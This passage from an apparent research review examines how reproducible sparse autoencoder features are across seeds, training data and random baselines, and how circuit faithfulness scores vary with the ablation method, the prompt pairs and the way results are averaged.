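### How both results can be right

Most unstable features can be unimportant even if the most important features are unstable, because there are so few of the most important ones. Across all of a model's features, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive rank correlation between importance and reproducibility, from 0.11 to 0.19 in every model. In GPT-2, the 50 most important features hardly ever recurred, but 60% of the top 300 did, compared with 47% of the whole dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues drew their unstable features at random, so their result describes the typical unstable feature.

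That probably does not explain everything. Their SAEs had about 1,600 unstable features. If 65 of those were tiles, as in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs, a random sample of 400 would contain about 16. In Delisle and Tan's experiment, removing one top-50 feature raised the loss by about 0.1 on average, so removing 16 tiles should have raised it noticeably.

A more likely explanation is that massive activations had little weight in Gerasimov and colleagues' data. Their SAEs explained 89% of GPT-2's variance, which is much closer to the 86% that Delisle and Tan's smaller SAEs explained outside PC1 than to the 99.6% those SAEs explained in total. If first tokens had made up a normal share of the data, Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs should have explained closer to 100%. Delisle and Tan's controls fit this explanation. When they ranked the features of the same GPT-2 SAEs by the loss on every position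 except the first, 70% of the top 50 recurred. Running the masking experiment with and without first tokens would settle the matter, but nobody has done so yet.

The inversion also depends on the model and the layer. Across models, the share of the top 50 features that recurs falls steeply as PC1's share of the variance rises. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 explains only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 recurred without correction.

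### Features that match but act differently

Both papers define recurrence by the direction of the decoder vectors. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched features also have the same effect on the model's output. Li trained ReLU SAEs from five seeds on layers of two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and matched features one to one by decoder cosine. Li then removed each feature and its match separately and compared the resulting changes in the image model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the original feature.

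Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed if its encoder or decoder cosine was 0.7 or lower. Among pairs with both cosines above 0.7, 59%, 79% and 89% passed in the three settings, so even a strict match often fails to reproduce a feature's effect.

The reason is that a feature's contribution depends on when and how strongly it fires as well as on where it points. Li shows that the relative difference between two features' contributions at the layer itself is:

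1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ measures how closely the two features' activations agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the best possible r, the expression cannot fall below 1 − (cρ)², so a pair stays within Li's limit of 0.25 only if cρ is at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 would exceed that limit even if they fired on the same tokens.

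Li also tried to rebuild the effect of a poorly matched feature from a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE. In each setting, at most 11 of several hundred or more such pairs passed this test. This is evidence against the view that a second SAE usually contains the same structure in other vectors. A shared subspace is evidently not enough to reproduce a particular feature's effect, at least in these image models.

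### Choosing features by ablation effect

Researchers commonly pick features by how much removing them damages the model, for example when they trace circuits made of features or look for spurious features in a classifier. In a model like GPT-2 or Qwen, a list of features picked this way will be mostly tiles, and a second team using another seed would get an almost entirely different list.

Delisle and Tan took five of each model's 50 top-ranked features and copied their values from one sentence into another whose subject differed in number, to see whether the model would switch between "is" and "are". With the ordinary ranking, GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen never switched. With PC1-aligned features filtered out, they switched in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively, and closely matching features from another seed's SAE worked about as well. Gemma-2-2B switched about 65% of the time with or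 without the filter.

Recurrence also depends on the type of ablation. Instead of setting features to zero, Delisle and Tan also tried replacing each active value with another value that the same feature takes elsewhere. With this method, 83% of the top 50 features in GPT-2 recurred without any correction, but only 28% did in Pythia-1.4B. Changing the ablation is therefore not a reliable substitute for dealing with PC1 directly. Filtering features by their alignment with PC1 requires only the activations' PC1 and the SAE's decoder, so researchers can apply it to published SAEs and to feature lists from earlier studies.

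## What survives a change of training data, and what random models and random dictionaries produce

The experiments so far changed only the seed, but a second team will often change the training text too. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of text affects how well SAEs trained with different seeds agree. They suspected that SAEs become unstable when trained on text unlike what the language model learned to predict.

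### Training on different text

To get text that suits a model, Cho and colleagues sampled it from the model itself, prompting it with only the start-of-document token. They compared this with web text and with instruction data (collections of requests and answers), which differs from the Pythia models' training data. For each model and text source, they trained two TopK SAEs from different seeds and counted the features that matched one-to-one between the two SAEs with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

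| Model | Self-generated | Alpaca (instructions) | FLAN (instructions) | The Pile (mostly web) | FineWeb (web) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 71.5% | 71.4% | 61.1% | | |
| Pythia 2.8B | 29.1% | 22.3% | 12.8% | | |
| GPT-2 | 52.6% | | | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | | | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | | | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | | | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | | | 10.7% | 9.4% |

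Training on FLAN clearly lowered agreement between seeds, but web text gave about the same agreement as the model's own text, or slightly more. Each percentage comes from a single pair of seeds, so a gap of one or two points means little. Agreement varied far more between models than between texts, though Cho and colleagues also changed the settings between models. They trained their Llama 3.1 8B SAEs with a much lower learning rate than the GPT-2 ones, and on only 150 million tokens. Agreement rises with longer training, so the short training may explain some of the lowest figures.

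Agreement between seeds did not predict usefulness here. Cho and colleagues trained classifiers on the SAEs' output for three tasks in six models. The SAEs trained on self-generated text did best in 12 of the 18 cases, even though they mostly agreed less across seeds than the SAEs trained on web text.

All of these figures compare two seeds on the same text. They do not show whether an SAE trained on the Pile finds the same features as one trained on FineWeb, which is a separate question. A seed selects among solutions to one training problem, while new text changes the problem. If a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens with typical strength a, leaving it out of the dictionary adds roughly

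p · a²

to the average squared error. Suppose that a chat model has a direction for refusing a request, active on one token in a thousand in chat logs and one in ten million on web pages. Leaving it out costs 10,000 times less on the web pages, so an SAE with limited space will probably use that space for something else, whatever its seed. A comparison of seeds would then show excellent agreement between dictionaries that all lack the refusal feature.

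Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how strongly a feature's frequency affects whether an SAE recovers it, using artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When the features varied widely in frequency, as they do in text, TopK SAEs recovered 43% of them and three other types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. Which features are frequent depends on the text, so the features an SAE learns should depend on it too.

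Training SAEs with several seeds on each of two texts would separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the text. If SAEs trained on different texts agree less than SAEs trained on the same text, the difference is due to the text. Cho and colleagues had the SAEs to run this comparison for all seven models, but they report agreement only between SAEs trained on the same text.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

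Text has regularities of its own, and an SAE might pick them up even if the language model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
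- the model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the output matrix
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control that keeps the trained weights but gives each token a fresh random vector every time it occurs

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature from texts that activate it, then used only that explanation to predict whether the feature was active on marked tokens in a text. They scored these predictions by AUROC, where random guessing gives 0.5.

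In Pythia 6.9B, the score curves for the trained model and the three randomised ones overlap, while the control stays near 0.5. This overlap is a finding about larger models, since in the smallest models the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the same kind of score separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The scores changed little with the quality of the SAE. On Pythia 1B, an SAE with only four active features per token and a dictionary twice as wide as the activations reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the standard SAE, yet its explanations scored about the same.

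A short calculation suggests why random networks can have explainable features. Suppose that the input vectors are sparse sums of directions, x = Dz + noise, where z records which directions are active. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

A random linear layer W turns an input Dz into WDz, which changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the sparse code z the same. A random layer can therefore pass on the sparse structure of its input, and an SAE can find it. Real layers are not linear, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that a random two-layer network made word vectors somewhat easier to reconstruct sparsely. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or add to it.

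The features from random networks were mostly simple. One responded to "papers", another to "small", and a third to "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". The language model explained the third as nouns for people or things that have authority over something. Heap and colleagues measured this simplicity by the entropy of each feature's activation across different tokens, which is zero if the feature responds to a single token and grows as the activation spreads over more. The entropy rose from early to late layers in trained models but stayed low in randomised ones. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

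Gerasimov and colleagues compared the stability of SAE features across seeds on GPT-2 and on a GPT-2 with random weights, using identical SAE training settings. Over a wide range of cosine thresholds, the trained model had a large group of stable features, while few of the random model's features were stable and most were unstable. Explanations of the random model's features could still score well, so stability revealed a difference that explanation scores might not, at least for this model and this kind of SAE.

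Given the calculation above, this result is a little surprising, because if a random network preserves the sparse code, every seed might be expected to find the same directions WD. The seeds may differ because the SAEs had only 16,384 features, while GPT-2 has 50,257 vocabulary tokens. If most features stand for single tokens, each seed has to leave many tokens out, and different seeds may leave out different ones. The unstable features of the trained GPT-2, which mostly respond to fragments of words, may arise for a similar reason. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test this explanation. It would also be useful to test ReLU SAEs, which are very stable on the trained model. If they were equally stable on a random one, stability would no longer distinguish the two models.

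### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, and larger ones on Llama 3 8B, in three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder vectors keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder vector can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.
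- Frozen encoder: the encoder vectors stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They then ran standard tests. Sparse probing picks the one or five features that best separate texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and trains a classifier on them. Guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing copies feature values from one subject to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A perfect edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features per token.

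| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated explanations, and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

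Korznikov and colleagues summarise this as random baselines matching trained SAEs, but the closest scores come from different baselines. The frozen decoder comes closest in one-feature probing but is far behind in causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE only in editing and scores lower in probing. In their tests, trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in one-feature probing and 20 of 30 in causal editing. With three seeds per group, differences that missed significance could still be real.

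The editing score averages two parts, whether the targeted fact changes and whether the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first part and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, every SAE, trained or restricted, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The test therefore has little power to distinguish good features from bad ones at those two layers, and only the layer 12 results are very informative.

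### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder is the baseline that comes closest to a trained SAE, and it is less random than it looks. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary direction lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting vectors is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the SAE cannot have learned the model's true features. But a decoder vector can partly match a feature without reaching a cosine of 0.8. Take a random starting vector r and a feature direction f perpendicular to it, both of length one. The vector

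d = 0.8r + 0.6f

has length one, obeys the limit, and has a cosine of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to r, and every decoder vector is free to point a good part of the way towards something meaningful.

Korznikov and colleagues' variations fit this reading. The causal editing score was 0.728, 0.712 and 0.681 with limits of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and 0.562 with a fully frozen decoder. Explained variance was 0.691 with a limit of 0.95 and 0.430 with the frozen decoder. A turn of 18 degrees, the most that a limit of 0.95 allows, was enough to recover much of what training achieves.

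The frozen decoder has a similar weakness as a baseline for probing and explanations, because both depend on when a feature is active, which the trained encoder determines. The frozen encoder is the strictest baseline for these two tests. It scored lowest in one-feature probing, though still much better than guessing, and most of its features had weak explanations. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to dictionary size, because among tens of thousands of random features some will correlate with any given property by chance, and the test picks the best one.

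These results weaken benchmark scores as evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. They are less damaging to the view that SAEs only need to be useful, but they affect how usefulness should be measured. If a random encoder scores 0.64 and a trained one 0.72, training the encoder adds 0.08, not the full 0.22 above 0.5. People who judge SAEs by proxy tasks would need to subtract the random-encoder baseline before crediting the learned features.

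Korznikov and colleagues call their work a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues claim only that average explanation scores cannot show that features reflect learned computation. The best evidence for SAEs comes from finer measures, which show that trained models yield abstract features and reproducible ones that random models mostly lack. Google DeepMind's team found SAEs useful for noticing things nobody had thought to look for, and none of the four tests of random dictionaries measures this ability.

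### Retraining the network itself

Much less is known about whether features recur when researchers retrain the network itself. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) tested this in one small experiment in *PHYSSAE* on physics-informed neural networks, which take a position x and a time t and return the solution of a differential equation at that point. Training penalises these networks for outputs that violate the equation. Patil and colleagues trained three networks from different seeds for each of six problems, including heat flow and a moving wave, and then trained three SAEs with 512 features on each network.

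The SAEs hardly agreed even on the same network. The average matched cosine was 0.353, compared with about 0.25 for random vectors in the network's 128 dimensions, and only 1.5% of features had a match above 0.7. The SAEs were also far from sparse, with 77 to 141 features active on a typical input, which is too many for the spark condition to hold in 128 dimensions.

Patil and colleagues argue that a feature's function is more stable than its direction. They removed the feature that best tracked a physical quantity, such as the steepness of the solution, and measured the smallest share of space and time that contained 80% of the resulting change. They state that this share had a standard deviation below 0.05 across retrained networks in four of the six problems. But the spreads in their results table range from 0.11 to 0.33. Those may also include differences between physical quantities,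 but the table as it stands does not support the claim.

Their correlations give somewhat better evidence. The highest correlation between any feature and a physical quantity averaged 0.68 to 0.94, depending on the problem, and varied by only 0.01 to 0.05 across the three networks. Yet the highest value, for the wave coordinate x − 30t, came from networks whose solutions were about 95% wrong. Patil and colleagues take this as a sign that a failing network can still learn the structure of the equation, but it could also mean that high correlations are easy to get here. Their significance test shuffled each physical quantity over the grid, which destroys its smoothness, whereas even an untrained network of this kind computes smooth functions of x and t. Comparing the results with SAEs trained on untrained networks would be a much stricter test.

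They also matched features only between SAEs on the same network. Decoder cosines would not work across separately trained networks, which can store the same information along entirely different directions. That comparison would have to use something both networks share, such as how strongly each feature responds at the same points x and t.

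## How circuit faithfulness scores depend on the ablation and the prompts

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers run the test, even when the circuit is fixed. The IOI circuit scored 87% on the test its discoverers chose, but it can score above 100% or below zero with other settings that look just as reasonable.

### Settings that change the score

The 87% is a logit difference recovered. Let M be the full model's logit difference on a prompt, and let C be the circuit's, with everything else ablated. Then:

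logit difference recovered = 100% × C / M

A score of 100% means the circuit favors the right name as strongly as the model does. A negative score means it favors the wrong name. A score above 100% is also an error, because the circuit then favors the right name more strongly than the model it is supposed to describe.

Wang and colleagues, who discovered the circuit, ablated whole attention heads, replacing their outputs with averages over about seven corrupted prompts per template. They kept each circuit head intact only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. Miller and colleagues changed these settings and recomputed the faithfulness score.

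| Setting | Original test | Alternative | Score under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part ablated | Nodes | Edges | Much higher |
| Replacement value | Mean over corrupted prompts | Value from one corrupted prompt | Lower |
| Token positions ablated | As the circuit specifies | All | Lower |
| Corrupted prompts behind each mean | About 7 per template | More | Higher |
| Clean prompts | Repeated name first or second | Repeated name first | Higher |

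The first row tests the original claim most directly, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, and this version ablates edges at those positions. Ablating a head sends a replacement value to every later component, while ablating an edge changes what only one component receives. The median score in the first row was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that such a result would have made Wang and colleagues trust the circuit less, and might have led them to include different edges.

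The direction of the test also matters. Wang and colleagues started from a clean run and ablated everything outside the circuit. An analyst can instead start from a corrupted run and paste in the clean activations of the circuit's heads. This is a weaker test of the circuit's edges, because each restored head passes its clean output to every later component, including along connections that the circuit leaves out.

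Other circuits were just as sensitive. In a four-layer model, a circuit for completing Python documentation (the docstring circuit) did much better under edge ablation with mean activations than with activations from a single corrupted prompt. A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays shows why the two can differ. Each corrupted prompt names an athlete from a different sport, so its activations push the model towards a wrong answer, and the circuit got 0% right. Mean activations favour no sport, so even a fully ablated model gets about a third right, which is chance level for three sports.

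### Averaging over prompts

There are two ways to combine results from several prompts into one faithfulness percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so the ratio of means is 89%. Dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, so the mean of ratios is 137.5%.

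The ratio of means is itself a weighted average of the per-prompt scores, with weights proportional to the model's own logit difference:

(4/4.5) × 75% + (0.5/4.5) × 200% = 89%

Prompts on which the model hardly prefers either name count for little in the ratio of means, but they count as much as any other prompt in the mean of ratios, where they tend to produce the extreme scores. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means. When Miller and colleagues took the mean of ratios instead, the IOI circuit's score rose substantially.

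Papers still differ on whether to average before or after dividing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ablates with means and divides the averages. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, ablates with activations from another prompt and averages the ratios. Both call the result faithfulness, but their scores are not comparable.

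These papers also subtract a baseline E, the score of the model with everything ablated:

faithfulness = (C − E) / (M − E)

Subtracting the baseline E makes little difference when E is close to zero, but E can be far below zero when the corrupted prompt has the opposite answer. With M = 4 and E = −4, a circuit that favors neither answer (C = 0) scores 0% without the subtraction and 50% with it.

Scores also vary from prompt to prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of scores on the IOI prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

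Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider this variation largely harmless. They found that the worst scores come from prompts on which the model's own behaviour is weak, so the formula divides by a small number. In the example above, the circuit's logit difference was off by 1 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, but the percentages were off by 25 and 100 points respectively. This explains the scores in the tens of thousands well, but it is less convincing for the spread in the middle half of the prompts, which extreme ratios don't affect.

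The problem grows when researchers look for a circuit behind a single answer. *Query Circuits* (2025) found the usual ratio unreliable on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and proposed a different measure. Barez and colleagues recommend scores that stay between 0 and 1. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, instead reports negative ratios unchanged, because they show that the ablation pushed the model below its score on the corrupted prompt.

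### The prompts on which a circuit does worst

A measure without a denominator avoids the dispute about small numbers. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions, which is zero when the two match and grows as they differ. They scored a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts for each of three circuits. The third, the greater-than circuit, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year.

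| Circuit | Mean, matched pairs | 99th percentile, matched | Maximum, matched | Mean, free pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 |

In matched pairs, the corrupted prompt differs from the clean one only in the details that matter for the task, such as the names. In free pairs, it can also have a different place and object. On the worst matched pairs, the IOI circuit gave wrong answers. For a prompt in which Stephen and Jacob visit a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone, the model predicted "Stephen" and the circuit confidently predicted "Jacob". Small denominators cannot explain this, so some of the variation between prompts reflects real failures of the circuit.

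The prompt pairing is partly responsible for the poor results, however. In three of the five worst cases that the paper lists for matched pairs, the corrupted prompt contained the repeated name from the clean prompt, so the ablation itself supplied evidence for the wrong answer. With free pairs, the IOI circuit did especially badly on prompts about kisses and necklaces, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The greater-than circuit did much better, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst free pairs.

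They also calculate how many prompts such a test needs. With 1,282 randomly chosen prompts, the sample's 96th percentile score has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 95th percentile. Testing for fairly rare failures therefore doesn't require many prompts, but a sample of this size reveals little about the very worst prompt.

The free pairs raised the IOI circuit's average divergence almost ninefold. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend these pairs by arguing that the published explanation of the circuit never mentions places or objects, so scrambling them should do no harm. But KL divergence covers the whole prediction, including the probabilities of "them" and "the", while the explanation covers only the choice between two names.

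### Tests with a pass mark

A faithfulness percentage alone does not establish whether a circuit is good enough. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) develop a statistical test for each of three properties of an ideal circuit: it performs like the model, contains everything the task needs, and has no unnecessary edges.

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outscore each other. The test allows the probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
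- Independence: once the circuit is knocked out, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

The tests covered six circuits. Two were in tiny transformers built with Tracr, a program that compiles code into transformer weights, so the correct circuits were known in advance. Another, the induction circuit, was in a small trained transformer and continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

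| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each prompt, not the size of the difference. A circuit can therefore pass by scoring far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half. A circuit that scores a hundredth of a logit below the model on every prompt fails, so failing the test does not show that a circuit is a poor approximation.

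The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, so they are far from arbitrary. In a simpler check, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that each of their 75 circuits outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size.

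Knocking a circuit out is a less reliable test. For IOI and greater-than, Shi and colleagues found that replacing only the circuit's activations with those from a corrupted prompt did more damage than replacing the whole model's. Replacing everything produces the model's normal answer to the corrupted prompt, while a partial replacement mixes signals from two prompts, which probably explains the greater damage. The pattern disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros instead.

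Comparing a circuit with random components does not show whether the circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this by also removing the circuits of other tasks, using six tasks and five language models. For most tasks, removing a circuit of attention heads and MLPs hurt performance more than removing random components of the same number and type. However, with the main discovery method they used, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. Much of these circuits consisted of MLPs that the model seems to need for everything. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. These conclusions held with both zero and mean ablation.

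### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude from this sensitivity that the prompts and the ablation together define the task. If ablated activations are set to zero, the IOI circuit has to include the parts of the model that signal that a name comes next. If they are replaced with their averages over the corrupted prompts, the ablated parts still provide that signal, and the circuit only has to pick the right name.

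One compiled transformer used as a test case computes, at every position, the share of characters so far that are an x. An attention head in its second layer uses an edge from the input only to learn each token's position. Replacing the edge's activation with its value on another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input, but setting it to zero destroys the positional information. The edge therefore belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under replacement from another input.

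An earlier study defined its reference circuits using zero ablation, but its search algorithms ablated with values from other inputs, and they seemed to miss edges. When Miller and colleagues defined the reference circuits with the same ablation as the search, all three algorithms recovered them perfectly. They had also adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges instead of nodes, so the change of reference circuits doesn't account for the whole improvement. The third algorithm, ACDC, already worked on edges, so it shows the effect of that change most clearly.

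The argument explains some of the differences in the earlier table better than others. Switching from zero ablation to mean ablation changes what the circuit has to do. Averaging over more corrupted prompts leaves the task the same and only brings the replacement value closer to the average the analyst wanted, so a score that rises with the number of prompts partly reflected sampling error. The choice between a ratio of means and a mean of ratios isn't part of the task either.

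Mean ablation and single-prompt replacement are both supposed to delete whatever differs between prompts and keep the rest, but they can have different effects. Suppose one component outputs 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, and a later component squares this number. The square is always 1, and it stays 1 if the analyst takes the output from another prompt. If the analyst uses the mean output, which is 0, the square becomes 0, a value the later component never produces in normal use. Mean ablation has therefore changed a value that was the same on every prompt.

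Some findings hold across ablation methods. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that see examples of addition in which every answer is one too high, and then continue the pattern. When the researchers ablated the attention heads responsible, accuracy on the off-by-one answers fell to 0% and accuracy on ordinary addition rose to 100%, whether they used zeros, means or values specific to each example.

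Causal scrubbing is a stricter test than any of these. It replaces an activation with one from another input that the explanation treats as equivalent, then checks that the output stays the same. Besides checking that the model outside the circuit is dispensable, as mean ablation does, it checks the explanation of what each part does. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studies models trained to have few connections, validates its circuits with mean ablation and acknowledges that they are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing.

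### Benchmarks and the ranking of circuits

A benchmark can settle these choices by convention. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a mechanistic interpretability benchmark, accept that the corrupted input largely defines the task, so they assign a fixed one to every prompt. They score faithfulness with the baseline formula above, at ten circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and summarise the resulting curve f(k) in two numbers:

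CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards methods that find components with a positive effect on the task. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is zero when circuits of every size behave exactly like the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CPR to find the parts that make a model good at a task, and CMD to explain the whole algorithm, including undesirable behaviour. But *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that CMD can get worse when a method correctly finds components that work against the right answer, because including them in its circuits lowers the faithfulness score f.

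Both numbers also depend mostly on large circuits. Five of the ten sizes contain 2% of the edges or fewer, but together they cover only 2% of the range of integration. A circuit that recovers nothing until it includes the whole model gets a CMD of about 0.75, because f is 0 up to half of the edges and then rises in a straight line to 1. Random circuits scored about this for IOI on GPT-2. Two methods can therefore differ greatly on the small circuits that people try to interpret and still have almost the same CMD.

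MIB's results can also test whether the ablation defines the task. Mueller and colleagues ran edge attribution patching with three kinds of replacement value: means, activations from the fixed corrupted input, and "optimal" values trained to disrupt the model as little as possible. They scored every circuit by ablating with activations from the corrupted input. They also ran each version on a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, and used AUROC to measure how well each version separated that circuit's edges from the others.

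| Replacement value used in the search | CMD, GPT-2 (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Corrupted input | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Searching with the corrupted input gave the best CMD, by a wide margin on GPT-2, but was slightly worse at finding the known edges. Its better CMD may come largely from using the same ablation for the search and the score, a possibility Mueller and colleagues also raise. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model with a known circuit, and the differences in AUROC are small.

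Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores rank circuits correctly. They made variants of published circuits by swapping some edges (or, for one task, attention heads) for others, so that all variants of a circuit were the same size. They scored each variant's faithfulness by KL divergence under three ablations, then measured how often it gave an acceptable answer on new prompts, which for most tasks meant the same answer as the intact model. A pair of variants is misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score does worse on the new prompts.

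| Task | Misranked, single-prompt values | Misranked, means | Misranked, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

For the greater-than task, choosing between two circuits by their zero-ablation score was no better than chance. However, the test on new prompts also ablated everything outside the circuit, using single-prompt values. That favours the first column, so the results in the other two partly reflect Miller and colleagues' point that different ablations pose different tasks. The errors in the first column are harder to dismiss because the score and the test used the same ablation, but they were mostly small, lowering accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points on average. Among circuits found by four automated search methods, the misranking rate with single-prompt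 values was higher, between 13% and 24%.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. Ablating the rest of the model changes the inputs to the remaining components, and some circuits perform better than others on these artificial inputs even though they are no closer to what the model normally does. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the signals from the intact model, which reversed the ranking in 96 of them. Because they selected both the pairs and the signals, the experiment shows that distortion can cause misranking but not how often it does.

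## How much discovered circuits change with resampled data and method settings

A faithfulness test evaluates a circuit that has already been found, but repeating the search with new prompts or another algorithm may produce a different circuit. To measure this variation, Méloux and colleagues treat the circuit as a statistical estimate, break the search into steps, and examine how much error each step adds.

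### From one prompt's effect to a circuit

The search begins with one edge e, a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x′. Let M(x) be the activation the edge carries on x, and let Y(x, m) be the model's score on x, such as the logit difference, when the analyst sets that activation to m. The effect S described earlier is then:

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

Nothing is uncertain yet, because the same two prompts always give the same number. Uncertainty enters when the analyst estimates the average effect μₑ from n pairs:

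Ŝ(e) = (1/n) Σᵢ S(e, xᵢ, xᵢ′)

A selection rule A, with settings Λ such as the cut-off, then turns the estimates for all edges into a circuit:

C = A({Ŝ(e)}, Λ)

The cut-off magnifies small errors. Suppose two edges are candidates for the last place in a circuit, their true average effects are 0.21 and 0.20, and each effect has a standard deviation across prompts of half its mean. With 100 prompts, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.01. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge is selected about a quarter of the time.

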